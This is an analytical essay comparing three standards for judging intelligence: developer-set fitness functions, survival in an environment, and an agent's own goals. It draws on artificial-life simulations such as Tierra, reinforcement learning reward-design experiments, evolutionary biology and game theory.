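Packard wanted the simplest model that would evolve, and gave its organisms only two genes. Bedau and colleagues describe a descendant of this model called Bugs. Its agents live on a grid with 50 patches of food, each three squares by three. An agent's genes list a move for each arrangement of food it can sense nearby. Living and moving use up food. An agent that runs out dies, and one that has stored enough has one offspring and gives it half its supply.

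No rule in Bugs ranks the moves, but some work better than others. The agents on a patch usually follow one another round a fixed cycle of squares, which has room for one agent per square. Larger groups produce more offspring to settle other patches, so longer cycles tend to spread, up to the nine squares in a patch. A world without a fitness function can therefore still limit what evolves in it, and here the designers set that limit when they chose the patch size.

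Some systems, like the experiment by Cicala and colleagues, combine the two kinds of selection. Taylor's example is Avida, in which programs copy themselves, as in Tierra, but also gain processor time by completing tasks set by a user. Taylor regards these tasks as a restriction because they direct every program towards the same unchanging problem, whereas rival programs keep creating new problems for each other.

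A user, though, may want one unchanging problem solved. Ray acknowledged that the programs that had evolved freely in Tierra "do no useful work". To make them useful, Ray next planned to insert pieces of ordinary software into them, score how well that software ran, and give them processor time according to the score.

### Rewards based on consequences

The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton express a milder preference for the environment in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They criticise training agents on human "prejudgement", in which an expert decides whether an action is good before anyone has seen its effects. They argue that an agent trained this way can't discover strategies the expert undervalues, so the expert's understanding limits what the agent can learn. An agent trained by experts 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem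 in terms of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's physics. People moved beyond both by testing ideas against the world.

Silver and Sutton therefore prefer "grounded" rewards, meaning signals from the environment after the agent acts. People can provide them, because people are part of the environment. Someone who eats a cake and says it was tasty gives a grounded reward, while an expert who approves the recipe in advance does not.

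Their main example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, which scored at medal level in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proof system. The system can accept a proof that no expert would have thought promising. But people wrote its rules, so a developer could equally call the proof system a very good test. AlphaProof is therefore better evidence for the value of exact feedback than for either view of who should set the standard.

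Silver and Sutton don't leave the choice of signals to the environment either. They list dozens of quantities that could serve as rewards, including profit, exam results, likes and energy consumption, but the environment doesn't determine which of them should be the goal. In their proposal, the user does. If a user asked for help getting fitter, for example, a neural network would turn the request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user would then report how satisfied they were, and this feedback would adjust the network. They describe this as two levels of optimisation, with the user's feedback as the top-level goal and the grounded signals below it.

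The environment supplies the measurements, and the user decides which ones matter. If harder training makes the user sleep less, a heart monitor and a sleep tracker can record the change but can't determine whether the training was worth it. The proposal is therefore closer to letting developers set the standard than its criticism of human judgement suggests, except that the user takes over part of the developer's role. Silver and Sutton expect the feedback to correct many badly chosen rewards, but they admit it can't guarantee perfect alignment.

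Sutton has also co-founded Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that never stop learning from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the lab's founders believe that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. If they are right, any test written in advance will leave out most of what an agent will meet. That is a good reason to judge agents by what happens when they act, but it doesn't determine which results are good.

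### Someone designed Tierra's world

Ray wrote no fitness function, but he wrote everything else, including the instruction set, the way programs find one another's code, and the rules for the "reaper" that deletes programs. Channon and Damper consider the reaper a degree of artificial selection because it removes programs based on their age and errors.

They also found that Tierra's most striking results were close to its starting point. Flipping one bit in the ancestor produces a parasite's parent, as Ray had reported. Flipping a different bit produces a hyper-parasite, a program that is immune to the parasite and makes the parasite's processor copy it. Taylor likewise concludes that parasites appeared because Tierra's design made them very easy to evolve. The efficiency gains also look less remarkable on inspection. According to Channon and Damper, unrolling the loop only required repeating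 neighbouring code. The 22-instruction program differs from the ancestor by some deletions and six mutations, three of which it didn't need.

A defender can accept all of this and still distinguish between designing a world and choosing which programs succeed in it. Ray wrote the ancestor to help debug the simulator and built in only the ability to copy itself. He also could not have ranked the programs in advance, because the success of a 45-instruction parasite depends on how many hosts are nearby. Physics, like the simulator, makes some things easy to evolve and others impossible, but we don't conclude that physics contains a fitness function.

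I think this reply is right about fitness functions, but it leaves the argument about foresight in a weaker position.

Taylor reserves the word "creative" for evolution that produces something fundamentally new, such as flight or the first use of light or sound. Tierra's programs can interact in only a few ways, so nothing comparable can happen in it, and Taylor describes most of the novelties in such systems as "more-of-the-same". Whoever designs a world can therefore limit what appears in it, as whoever designs an objective can, though less tightly.

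### Survival need not favour intelligence

One of Tierra's settings shows how much the rules of a world can matter. Each program gets turns on the processor, and Ray could make the length of a turn depend on the length of the program. Suppose that a program of $L$ instructions gets turns proportional to $L^{p}$, and that the work of copying it is proportional to $L$. The number of turns it needs to make one copy is then proportional to

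$$\frac{L}{L^{p}} = L^{1-p}$$

If $p$ is 0, all turns are equally long, and an 80-instruction program needs twice as many turns as a 40-instruction one. If $p$ is 1, they need the same number. If $p$ is greater than 1, the longer program reproduces faster.

Ray studied parasites and their hosts in detail only in worlds that favoured short programs. In such a world, any ability that doesn't help a program reproduce is a burden. Ray's team later wrote a more elaborate ancestor with ten parallel processes, two for reproduction and eight for sensing its surroundings. Taylor reports that by 1998 they had managed only to stop its descendants from degenerating into pure reproducers, and that even this required new kinds of mutation imposed by the system. Barricelli had met a related problem decades earlier. When two of his organisms competed for the same space, they played a simple game, and the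 winner reproduced there. Those that became good at the game often fell victim to parasites.

Ray's other runs provide a partial reply, because they show that survival does not always favour short programs. With $p$ set to 1, programs of around 80 instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion steps, then gave way within a million or two steps to programs of roughly 400 to 800 instructions. In one run that favoured long programs, they grew to more than 23,000 instructions. But a program's length doesn't necessarily reflect how sophisticated it is. The program with the unrolled loop was less than half as long as the ancestor and used a more complex method.

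Another reply is that Tierra was too simple an environment to require intelligence. Silver and Sutton mention an argument that even one simple goal, pursued very effectively in a complex environment, may require a wide range of skills. This may be true of some goals, but survival on Earth doesn't seem to be one of them, since bacteria live in the same complex world as people and do very well without most of our skills.

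Bedau and colleagues compared two artificial worlds, Evita and Bugs, with the fossil record. They gave a counter to every genotype in the models and every taxonomic family in the fossil record. Each counter rose for as long as its genotype or family existed, and the researchers added up the counters of everything present at a given time. This total tended to rise through the fossil record but showed no such trend in either model. The total reflects variety and persistence but doesn't directly measure intelligence, since a family of clams counts as much as an equally old family of apes. Both models were also very simple. Still, the result weakens the argument from precedent, because these worlds had no scorer but did not develop as life on Earth has.

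Defenders of the environmental standard could accept that the 22-instruction program is more intelligent than the ancestor in a world that favours short programs. That is consistent, but few people would call it intelligence. They could instead count only environments in which unintelligent agents fail, but identifying those environments would require another standard of intelligence. The environment is therefore more convincing as part of the explanation of how intelligence arose than as a measure of it.

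### How the survivors got their abilities

Even this explanatory role is open to question, because selection by the environment may explain why creatures with a certain ability remain without explaining how they acquired it. Riegler (2008), in *Natural or Internal Selection?*, borrows an example from the philosopher André Ariew, in which a school admits only children who can read at a third-grade level. The rule explains why everyone in the class can read that well, but not how any of them learned. Some may have had lessons from their parents, while others may have learned despite an unhelpful home.

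Riegler answers by adding "internal selection". The parts of an organism have to work together, and an embryo in which a change disrupts the other parts dies before it has to survive in the outside world. Riegler quotes a comparison with a car company, where it would be disastrous to rely on customers to find out whether an engine was installed properly. Riegler doesn't dispute that the environment removes creatures that can't survive in it.

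But the school example leaves out repetition. A school admits a class once, whereas in evolution each generation descends, with changes, from the survivors of the one before. Channon and Damper credit this cumulative process with producing new structures. In Tierra, for example, the 51-instruction parasite that got round the hosts' resistance descended directly from the 45-instruction parasite, with seven instructions replacing a single instruction. Selection had kept the 45-instruction parasites in existence until that change occurred. It therefore explains part of how the new ability arose, and the sources of variation, which produced the seven instructions, explain the rest.

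Ariew's example applies equally to objectives written by developers, so it gives them no advantage. GenProg's tests determined which programs to keep, but the changes came from the routine that altered the copies. A standard can also measure an ability well without explaining it, just as a reading test can be accurate without teaching anyone to read.

Riegler's biological examples show another problem with treating survival as a sign of success. Giraffes have seven neck vertebrae, like almost all mammals, although a swan can have 25 and a giraffe has to bend awkwardly to drink. Giraffes inherited this number from their ancestors; it isn't an adaptation to their present surroundings. A creature's survival shows that its traits together were good enough, but not that the environment favoured each of them.

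## When the agent has goals of its own

A giraffe bends down to drink because it is thirsty, not because it is trying to leave descendants, and it has no developer. The third view of intelligence takes the agent's own goals, such as quenching thirst, as the standard.

We often judge people this way. A student who wants to leave school and fails an exam on purpose hasn't shown a lack of intelligence. But if achieving one's goals were enough, an agent that wanted only to stay where it was would be more intelligent than a scientist who spent years failing to cure a disease. Defenders can reply that hard goals should count for more, or that an intelligent agent could achieve many kinds of goals. Someone other than the agent then has to decide which goals are hard and which kinds to include, much as developers do when they choose a test.

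### Goals that form as the agent does

Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence assumes an agent that already has a goal and a clear boundary separating it from its environment. Setting a goal means setting a problem, so the definition covers how well an agent solves problems but not how it comes to have them.

An agent has to prefer some outcomes before it can act intelligently. Weinbaum and Veitas consider a "universal goal" that includes every goal so as to favour none, and call it absurd because whatever an agent does to achieve some of the goals will frustrate others. Hibbard's proof that all agents score the same when every environment counts equally supports a similar conclusion.

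Weinbaum and Veitas's alternative, open-ended intelligence, is a process rather than an ability. The agent, its boundary and its goals take shape together as it makes sense of its surroundings. Babies, for example, learn to talk although nothing they say at first is clear. Weinbaum and Veitas also describe agents that meet without knowing each other's goals and form new ones as they interact. They think the standard definition excludes such cases, but that claim seems too strong. An environment in Legg and Hutter's formula can respond to everything that has happened so far, so it can contain another program whose goals change. However, what counts as success for the agent being tested can't change, because the formula adds up the environment's rewards whatever the agent has come to want.

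Weinbaum and Veitas concede that one can never speak clearly of open-ended intelligence, so the idea is hard to use as a standard. If a child loses interest in stacking blocks and takes up drawing, the idea helps describe the change, but we can't use it to tell whether the child has become more intelligent, or whether another child is developing better.

### Tests that an agent uses for its own ends

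*What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* (Bruiger, 2021) is more definite about where an agent's own goals come from. An organism depends on its surroundings to stay alive, so what happens there matters to it. Nothing matters to a tool in this way, so Bruiger concludes that it has only intelligence derived from whoever designs or uses it.

This distinction affects what a test can measure. Bruiger compares setting a test to presenting a game. The tester assumes the object is to win, but the agent may absorb the game and its rules into its own goals. Suppose a tester times how long a rat takes to reach the food at the end of a maze. A hungry rat may run straight there, while a well-fed one explores the side passages. The second rat gets a worse score even if it knows the maze better. A score therefore reflects both what an agent can do and what it wants to do. Testers usually try to separate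 the two by offering a reward they expect the agent to want.

Bruiger also defines intelligence biologically, as the ability to survive, and accepts that this makes all living things intelligent. That moves the third view close to the second, because the organism's basic goal is to persist in its environment. But an agent's goals can conflict with its survival. A mountaineer who reaches a dangerous summit has attained a goal by accepting a greater risk of dying, and we wouldn't normally say that the mountaineer's real goal must have been to survive.

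### Agents that ignore reward

*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) shows how an agent that doesn't care about the test scores on universal intelligence. The paper extends the formula to allow punishments, so each reward lies between −1 and 1. Every environment then has a mirror image that works the same way, except that rewards and punishments are swapped.

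Consider an agent that always presses the left button. If it earns a total of 0.6 in one environment, it gets −0.6 in the mirror image, because the change of sign makes no difference to what it does. When both environments have complexity $K$, their contributions to its score cancel:

$$2^{-K}(0.6) + 2^{-K}(-0.6) = 0$$

The same happens with every other pair, so the agent's universal intelligence is exactly zero. Alexander and Hutter prove this for any agent whose actions do not depend on its rewards.

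The proof works only on reference machines where each environment is exactly as complex as its mirror image. Alexander and Hutter construct such machines by having every program begin with a bit that determines whether to reverse the rewards. Changing that bit turns an environment into its mirror image without making the program longer. On a machine without this symmetry, an agent that ignores reward can score above or below zero.

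A score of zero seems right for the agent that always presses left, but the theorem also gives zero to more impressive agents. A chess program that chooses moves based only on the board position ignores reward. It does well in an environment that rewards winning and equally badly in the mirror image, which punishes winning, because it keeps winning there too. These scores cancel, and its total is zero, the same as the button-presser's.

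Whether this is a fault depends on what the measure is for. Someone who wants an agent that can discover what earns points in an unfamiliar environment, and then do it, should accept the score of zero. The chess program can't do this, since its programmers had to build in the aim of winning. But a zero is misleading if the test is meant to measure every kind of intelligence. Imagine a person who takes the test, ignores the points and spends the time working out how each environment operates. That person would also get zero, even though they might understand the environments better than anyone who earned a high score.

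Alexander and Hutter discuss a related problem with negative scores. A person who gets every answer wrong on a true-or-false test probably knows the right answers. Alexander and Hutter therefore suggest that the absolute value of the score is an equally valid measure. This would credit an agent that consistently seeks punishment, but not the person who ignores the points, whose score would still be zero. To credit that person, a tester would have to score progress towards what the person wants.

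The tester would also need evidence of that goal apart from the person's success. Otherwise, the tester could watch any agent and then choose a goal that gives it a perfect score, much like Leike and Hutter's environments that reward an agent for doing whatever it would do anyway. We can ask people what they want and offer animals a choice, though neither method is completely reliable. In a simulation, researchers can inspect the reward function the agent learns from.

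### The optimal reward function

Singh and colleagues used such simulations to separate an agent's goal from the standard its designers judge it by. They point out that an animal's reward signals always come from inside the animal, for example from its dopamine system. Food is outside, but the brain produces the signal that makes eating it rewarding. In their experiments, the reward function provides this internal signal, while a fitness function scores the agent's whole life.

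Their optimal reward function is the one that gives a particular learner the highest expected fitness. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r_A \in R_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P(E)} \; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A),\, E \rangle} \, [F(h)]$$

Here $A$ is the agent, including the way it learns, and $R_A$ is the set of reward functions it could have. $E$ is an environment drawn from a distribution $P(E)$, $h$ is the history of one lifetime there, and $F(h)$ is the fitness of that lifetime. To find $r_A^*$, one would give the same learner each reward function in turn, run it for many lifetimes in different environments, and pick the function with the highest average fitness.

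In the experiment with the hungry and thirsty creature, the grid had 36 squares, divided into four areas by walls with gaps in them. Food and water were in two of the corners, which varied between creatures. Eating removed hunger for a single step. Drinking removed thirst for longer, with a one-in-ten chance at each step that it would return. Since a thirsty creature could not eat, it had to keep walking between the two corners.

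The creature learned by Q-learning, which maintains an estimate of the future reward for each action in each situation and corrects the estimate after every step. Its reward depended only on whether it was hungry and whether it was thirsty. The best reward function had these values:

| State of the creature | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | −0.01 |
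| Thirsty but not hungry | 1.0 |
| Neither hungry nor thirsty | 0.5 |

The creature was hungry most of the time, so the top two rows mattered most. They differ by 0.04, the penalty for thirst. Fitness was highest at this value and fell on both sides of it. Some other reward functions kept the creature free of thirst for much longer, but they rewarded this so heavily that it did not eat often enough.

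### Why rewarding fitness can reduce it

An agent can do better on a score when it is rewarded for more than the score itself. If the thirsty creature were rewarded only for the steps on which it was not hungry, it would get no immediate reward for drinking. To learn that water was useful, it would have to drink, cross the grid, eat, and gradually trace the reward back to the water. With an added penalty for thirst, drinking helps immediately, so the creature learns sooner and has more of its life left to eat.

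The advantage therefore comes from the learner's limits. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a simple reward for fitness would suffice if the creature lived long enough in an unchanging environment and could perceive and remember everything relevant. They also cite the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that people who fully understood how the world works would do best by simply maximising their expected number of descendants. People lack that understanding, so also wanting things like food and sex has evolutionary value.

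A second experiment by Singh and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. A simulated bird lived for 10,000 steps among three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. The bird couldn't see the worm until it reached the same square. When it ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of another corridor. Fitness was the number of worms eaten, averaged over 200 simulated environments.

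| What the bird learned from | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Reward for eating only | 1.086 |
| No reward, so it moved at random | 60.51 |
| Best combination of eating and novelty | 408.70 |

The bird that learned only from eating did far worse than one that moved at random. It planned carefully, but its model of the world assumed that its current surroundings contained all the information it needed. The model couldn't represent that the next worm would appear somewhere else. It kept predicting food where the bird had already found some, so the bird got stuck.

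The best reward function added a bonus for novelty, equal to $1 - 1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. Repeating an action immediately gave a bonus of 0, and repeating it after ten steps gave 0.9. The bonus had a weight of 0.989, compared with 0.147 for eating. The bird still had the same faulty model, but it now searched the corridors systematically. Without some weight on eating, the bird would have had no reason to eat the worms it found.

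The set of reward functions includes the one based on fitness alone, so the best function in the set can't do worse than that one. The experiments show how large the gap is and what form the better rewards take. The researchers designed simple worlds in which a limited learner would have trouble, and they included novelty because they expected exploration to help. The experiments therefore show that rewarding fitness directly can fail badly, but they don't show how often it does.

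A limited agent may serve its developers' goals better if its own goals are different from theirs. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue for designing rewards with this in mind. Finding such a reward is difficult because, as *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* points out, trying every candidate, as the early experiments did, does not scale. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) instead adjust the reward function gradually during the agent's life.

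### Goals that evolve

In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman let evolution shape the goals of artificial agents. Each agent inherited two neural networks, according to *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang, 2021). The evaluation network produced a reward based on how well things were going for the agent, and its weights stayed fixed throughout the agent's life. The action network chose what the agent did and learned from those rewards.

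Mutations could change what the agents found rewarding, and selection could then favour the changes that helped. An agent with a poor evaluation network might learn very efficiently and still fail, because its action network would learn the wrong behaviour while improving by the evaluation network's standard.

Muszyński and colleagues tried a similar idea on the video game Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth. Each reward function assigned 0 or 1 to each of three ball positions: behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles, and behind the agent's own paddle. This gave eight possible functions. The researchers trained an agent on each and repeatedly eliminated the functions that did worst at three goals: winning points, losing points and keeping the ball in play.

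When the goal was to win, the surviving reward function was the obvious one, which rewarded the agent for getting the ball past the opponent. When the goal was to keep the ball in play, the surviving function rewarded both the time the ball spent between the paddles and getting it past the opponent, even though that ends the rally. When the goal was to lose, the surviving function gave zero reward everywhere. An agent with that function has nothing to learn from, so it plays badly and loses, as the researchers wanted. Several other functions did almost as well by confusing the agent. On the third view of intelligence, such an agent deserves no credit for losing because it wasn't trying to lose.

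*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) points out that evolution slowly aligns rewards with fitness, but evolving rivals keep changing what fitness requires, so there may be no final reward function to reach. A taste that once helped an animal survive can become harmful when its competitors or predators change.

Abrantes and colleagues avoid this problem by rewarding agents for the survival and reproduction of their genes, including the copies that relatives carry. In two simple simulated worlds, their agents survived and reproduced better than agents from a leading evolutionary algorithm. They compared their method with an algorithm that doesn't use what happens during an agent's life, not with the same learner under a different reward, so their result doesn't contradict the experiments with the creature and the bird. They acknowledge that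 the method works only in a simulation, where the programmer can see which genes each agent carries and supply the reward from outside.

### Curiosity and play

Some goals that evolution produced have no obvious connection with survival. In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow reported that monkeys would work for hours on mechanical puzzles without any reward. Psychologists call this intrinsic motivation, which means doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself.

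Singh and colleagues produced something similar in a world with two boxes. To eat, an agent had to open a closed box that contained food and eat the food on the next step, before it escaped. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. Of the 54,000 reward functions they tried, the best made hunger slightly less unpleasant while a box was opening. The agent therefore spent the first half of its life opening boxes, with no benefit to its fitness. When food arrived, it already knew how to open the boxes, while an agent with the best reward based on fitness alone still had to learn.

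An observer watching the first half of that life might call the behaviour pointless by the fitness standard, and the fitness score at that stage would support that judgement. Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic motivation differs from other motivation in degree. Play contributes to reproduction less directly than sex does, but both are only predictors of evolutionary success.

Other researchers write intrinsic rewards by hand. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews several that an agent can calculate from its own observations. One of them is empowerment, which measures how much control an agent has over what happens next:

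$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a \mid s)} \left[ H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s) \right]$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is high if the agent's actions can lead from its current state $s$ to many different next states $S'$. The second term is the uncertainty about $S'$ that remains once we know the agent's action $A$. An agent that can reliably move to any of four neighbouring squares on a grid has an empowerment of 2 bits, and one that can reliably choose any of 1,024 settings on a control panel has an empowerment of 10 bits.

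An agent that seeks empowerment may therefore stay at the control panel indefinitely. Belikov describes similar traps. A curious agent that seeks whatever it can't predict may keep watching random noise, and two agents that seek empowerment may exchange meaningless messages forever, because each can reliably control the other's reply. Belikov doubts that a better reward alone can prevent this and proposes limiting the agents' energy instead. Every action would use energy, and an agent that ran low would lose control of its movements, so it would have to leave the panel to recharge. Belikov has proposed experiments to test this but does not report results.

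The agent at the control panel has, by its own standard, found an excellent place and stayed there, though it may look unintelligent. Belikov counts this as a failure because the aim of the research is to produce increasingly complex behaviour, which is the researcher's goal and not the agent's. The proposed remedy uses the environment to make the agent's goal harder to satisfy in this way.

### Whose goals they are

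Hamidi and Deacon question whether any of these goals belong to the agents. They argue that an agent whose reward function comes from an engineer is following the engineer's standard of success, not its own. Adding curiosity or empowerment doesn't help, because an engineer designed those rewards too. Crediting evolution doesn't explain where goals first came from, since evolution requires organisms that already maintain and copy themselves.

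Hamidi and Deacon look for an answer in the origin of life. In one model, certain molecules speed up one another's production, while others assemble into a container. Either process alone would use up its materials and stop. The two can support each other, because the container keeps the reacting molecules close together and their reactions supply the parts for repairing it. Such a system can succeed or fail at keeping itself going, without a designer having to decide what counts as success. They admit that they have not shown how anything like this leads to the goals of an animal with a brain.

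Their requirement may be too strict. People get their hunger from evolution and many of their ambitions from parents and teachers, but we still regard these goals as their own. It is unclear, then, why an engineer's involvement should always prevent a goal from being a machine's own. Hamidi and Deacon could answer that people, unlike current machines, also have to keep themselves alive. That answer, like Bruiger's account, would make the third view depend on survival.

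They also argue that an agent's own goals may not fit into a single reward. Suppose a forager wants as much food as possible while keeping its risk of death to 10% a day. Going out brings 10 units of food and a 20% risk, while staying at home brings no food and no risk. The best plan is to go out on half the days, chosen at random, for an average of 5 units and a 10% risk. If we replaced this goal with a fixed reward for food and a fixed penalty for risk, the forager should always choose the option with the higher expected reward. If the two options were equal, any mixture of them would be equally good. No such reward makes going out on half the days better than every other plan, so a measure that adds up rewards can't fully represent what this forager wants.

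The simulations avoid these difficulties because the researchers chose both the fitness function and the rewards. They show that an agent's goal can differ from the standard others judge it by, and that this difference sometimes improves its score. But the researchers chose to judge the agents by fitness before the experiments began, so the results can't show that fitness was the right standard. An agent with too large a reward for water avoids thirst but eats too little. It does badly by its designers' standard and may do very well by its own, and the experiment can't determine which standard is the right measure of its intelligence.

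## Whether the two standards come to the same thing

An agent's own goals can clearly differ from the standard its developers judge it by. It is less clear whether the developers' standard differs from the environment's. They might be the same standard described in two ways, in which case people who argue over them are only arguing about words.

The philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. In *Verbal Disputes*, he discusses a famous example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, so that the trunk always stays between them. People argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel, but they have nothing left to argue about once they choose a meaning for "going round". He does go round it if that means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not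 if it means being in front of it, then on its right, behind it and on its left.

### The argument, premise by premise

The argument that the dispute over standards is only about words has two premises. The first is that we can write any pattern of survival as a function that gives each agent's number of descendants. If one program on a grid leaves 40 copies and another leaves 3, their scores are 40 and 3, and a developer could use the same scores to choose between them.

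The other premise is that every fitness function operates inside some environment. Users and their tests are part of the environment of a program that GenProg is breeding, just as frost is part of a plant's. Bennett (2025), in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, makes the same point about any AI built for a purpose. The developer, who decides whether the AI has fulfilled that purpose, is part of its environment.

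Each side can then restate its view in the other's terms. People who favour the environment can describe intelligent agents as scoring highly on a fitness function that counts descendants, while people who favour developers can describe them as surviving in an environment where developers delete the failures.

But this last restatement works only if the developers' scores fully determine which agents survive. They did not in the polynomial experiment by Cicala and colleagues, where the researchers' score and the number of descendants were both functions from programs to numbers but ranked the programs differently. The two premises show that the standards have the same form, but not that they agree.

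The premise about survival needs a repair too, because an agent's number of descendants depends on which other agents are present.

### Rock, paper and scissors

In *Failure to progress*, Greig and Ono (2021) imagine a population of rocks that reproduce. A mutant piece of paper appears, and its descendants replace the rocks. Scissors then evolve and replace the paper. But scissors lose to rock, so if a rock appeared next, the population would end up where it began, even though each of the three newcomers had been an improvement on the population it entered.

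No fixed score for each strategy can reproduce the results of rock-paper-scissors. Paper would have to score higher than rock, and scissors higher than paper, so scissors would have to score higher than rock. But rock beats scissors, so rock would also have to score higher than scissors.

A score that takes the population as input has no such difficulty. Let $r$, $p$ and $s$ be the shares of rock, paper and scissors in the population. Suppose each individual leaves two offspring, plus one if it meets a strategy it beats and minus one if it meets a strategy that beats it. The expected numbers of offspring are

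$$W_{\text{rock}} = 2 + s - p, \qquad W_{\text{paper}} = 2 + r - s, \qquad W_{\text{scissors}} = 2 + p - r$$

| Population | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost all rock | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Almost all paper | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Almost all scissors | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Equal shares | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The best strategy changes even though the formulas stay fixed, because each winner changes the population by winning. The translation argument therefore holds only if its function takes both the agent and the population as inputs.

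How much a fixed score misses depends on the game. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) call a game transitive if every player has a rating and the difference between two players' ratings gives the result of their match. In such a game, it doesn't matter which opponent we use to compare the players. In a cyclic game, each player's wins against some opponents cancel its losses to others. They prove that every game of the kind they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

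Suppose paper beats rock by 3 points, scissors beat paper by 1, and rock beats scissors by 2. We can split these results into a pure cycle, in which every winner wins by 2, and a fixed score that puts paper 1 point above the other two. Paper beats rock by 2 + 1 = 3 and loses to scissors by 2 − 1 = 1. A fixed score can represent paper's extra point but not the cycle. Real games typically have both parts, according to *A-PSRO* (2023), a study of how to learn strategies for them.

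Balduzzi and colleagues propose rating populations of agents instead of individual agents. Each population plays its best mixture of strategies, so adding a strategy can never worsen its result against another population. A population with rock, paper and scissors is therefore at least as good as one with only rock. Lasting progress becomes possible again, but only because someone has decided to judge populations rather than the agents in them.

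### A cycle in yeast

A similar cycle has appeared in a laboratory. Buskirk, Rokes and Lang (2020), in *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, studied yeast that had evolved for 1,000 generations. They had frozen samples at intervals, so they could grow ancestors in competition with their descendants. In one population, yeast from generation 335 was 3.8% fitter than the original, and yeast from generation 1,000 was 1.2% fitter than yeast from generation 335. If these gains added up, yeast from generation 1,000 would have been about 5% fitter than the original, but it often lost when the two competed directly.

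The original yeast carried a virus that made a toxin and protected its host from it. By generation 335 the virus no longer made the toxin, and by generation 1,000 it no longer gave protection either. The latest yeast was therefore well adapted to its neighbours but not to its toxin-making ancestor. When the researchers removed the virus from the ancestor, the latest yeast was 4.3% fitter than the ancestor. With the virus present, the latest yeast could win if it made up a large enough share of the starting mixture.

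Greig and Ono explain that the toxin was useless once all the competitors were resistant. But Buskirk and colleagues found that losing the toxin gave the yeast no measurable benefit. The mutant viruses spread because they outcompeted the original virus inside individual cells. Selection was therefore acting on the viruses and the yeast at the same time. Because a change could help a virus without helping its host, anyone who writes survival as a function first has to decide whose descendants to count.

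It is unclear how often such cycles occur. Greig and Ono call circular competition common in nature, while the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Rock, Paper, Scissors* (2020) describes a model that explains why it is rare. Buskirk and colleagues know of no other case in a single line of descent. If cycles are rare, a fixed score may often approximate biological fitness well, but even one cycle shows that it can fail to.

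### A developers' score that depends on rivals

Developers can also write a score that depends on the rivals a program faces. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, did this for Core War, a game in which programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to crash one another. In a battle between $N$ warriors that lasts $T$ steps, the warriors still running at each step split $N/T$ points equally. If two warriors fight and one crashes halfway through, the crashed warrior gets 0.5 points and the survivor gets 1.5. The researchers wrote this rule, so it is a fitness function, but it rewards warriors for outlasting their rivals.

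A language model wrote and altered the Core War warriors, and each round was a search for one that could beat earlier champions. When new warriors faced only the latest champion, many champions formed rock-paper-scissors cycles. When they faced up to ten earlier champions, 77% fewer cycles formed. Core War evidently allows warriors that are good against many opponents. Facing more opponents would not help in rock-paper-scissors itself, where no strategy beats all the others.

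The score could not show whether the warriors were improving overall. As long as one warrior is still running, the warriors in a battle share all $N$ points, so their average score is 1 however good they are. To measure progress, Kumar and colleagues tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors. The number that each champion beat or tied with rose over the rounds. Competition had produced the champions, but the evidence that they were better came from opponents the researchers chose.

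### What the translation leaves out

Two engineers might agree about how a copier that can sort lists will fare against faster copiers that can't, but disagree about which is better. If they couldn't use the word "better", they would have no fact left to dispute, so to that extent their disagreement is verbal.

But Chalmers points out that disputes over words can matter when something practical depends on them, as with the wording of a law or a contract. If the engineers can keep only one version, or a client has promised to pay for a better one, they have to choose a standard. In such cases, some differences between the two kinds of standard remain even when one is rewritten as the other.

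Developers know their own test beforehand, while people usually have to observe biological fitness, but this is only a difference of degree. The formulas for rock, paper and scissors predict every takeover, and some prediction is possible even in Core War. A simple statistical model using only a warrior's code accounted for 46% of the variation in how many human-written warriors that warrior could beat or tie with.

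The standards also differ in whether they change when agents succeed. GenProg's tests stay the same whichever programs pass them, whereas in rock-paper-scissors, the more successful paper is, the better scissors does. Developers can choose a score that changes in this way, as Kumar and colleagues did, or one that doesn't. Where rivals compete to reproduce, nobody can keep biological fitness from changing without controlling the rivals.

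A developer can revise a test directly, as GenProg's users could have done by adding a check that rejects empty lists. To change how many copies a parasite left in Tierra, Ray had to change the rules of that world and see what survived. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), simulated agents inherit their reward functions from their parents, with mutations, and die of hunger or old age. No central rule picks out the best reward functions. A researcher who disliked the rewards that evolved would have to change the conditions in which the agents live and reproduce.

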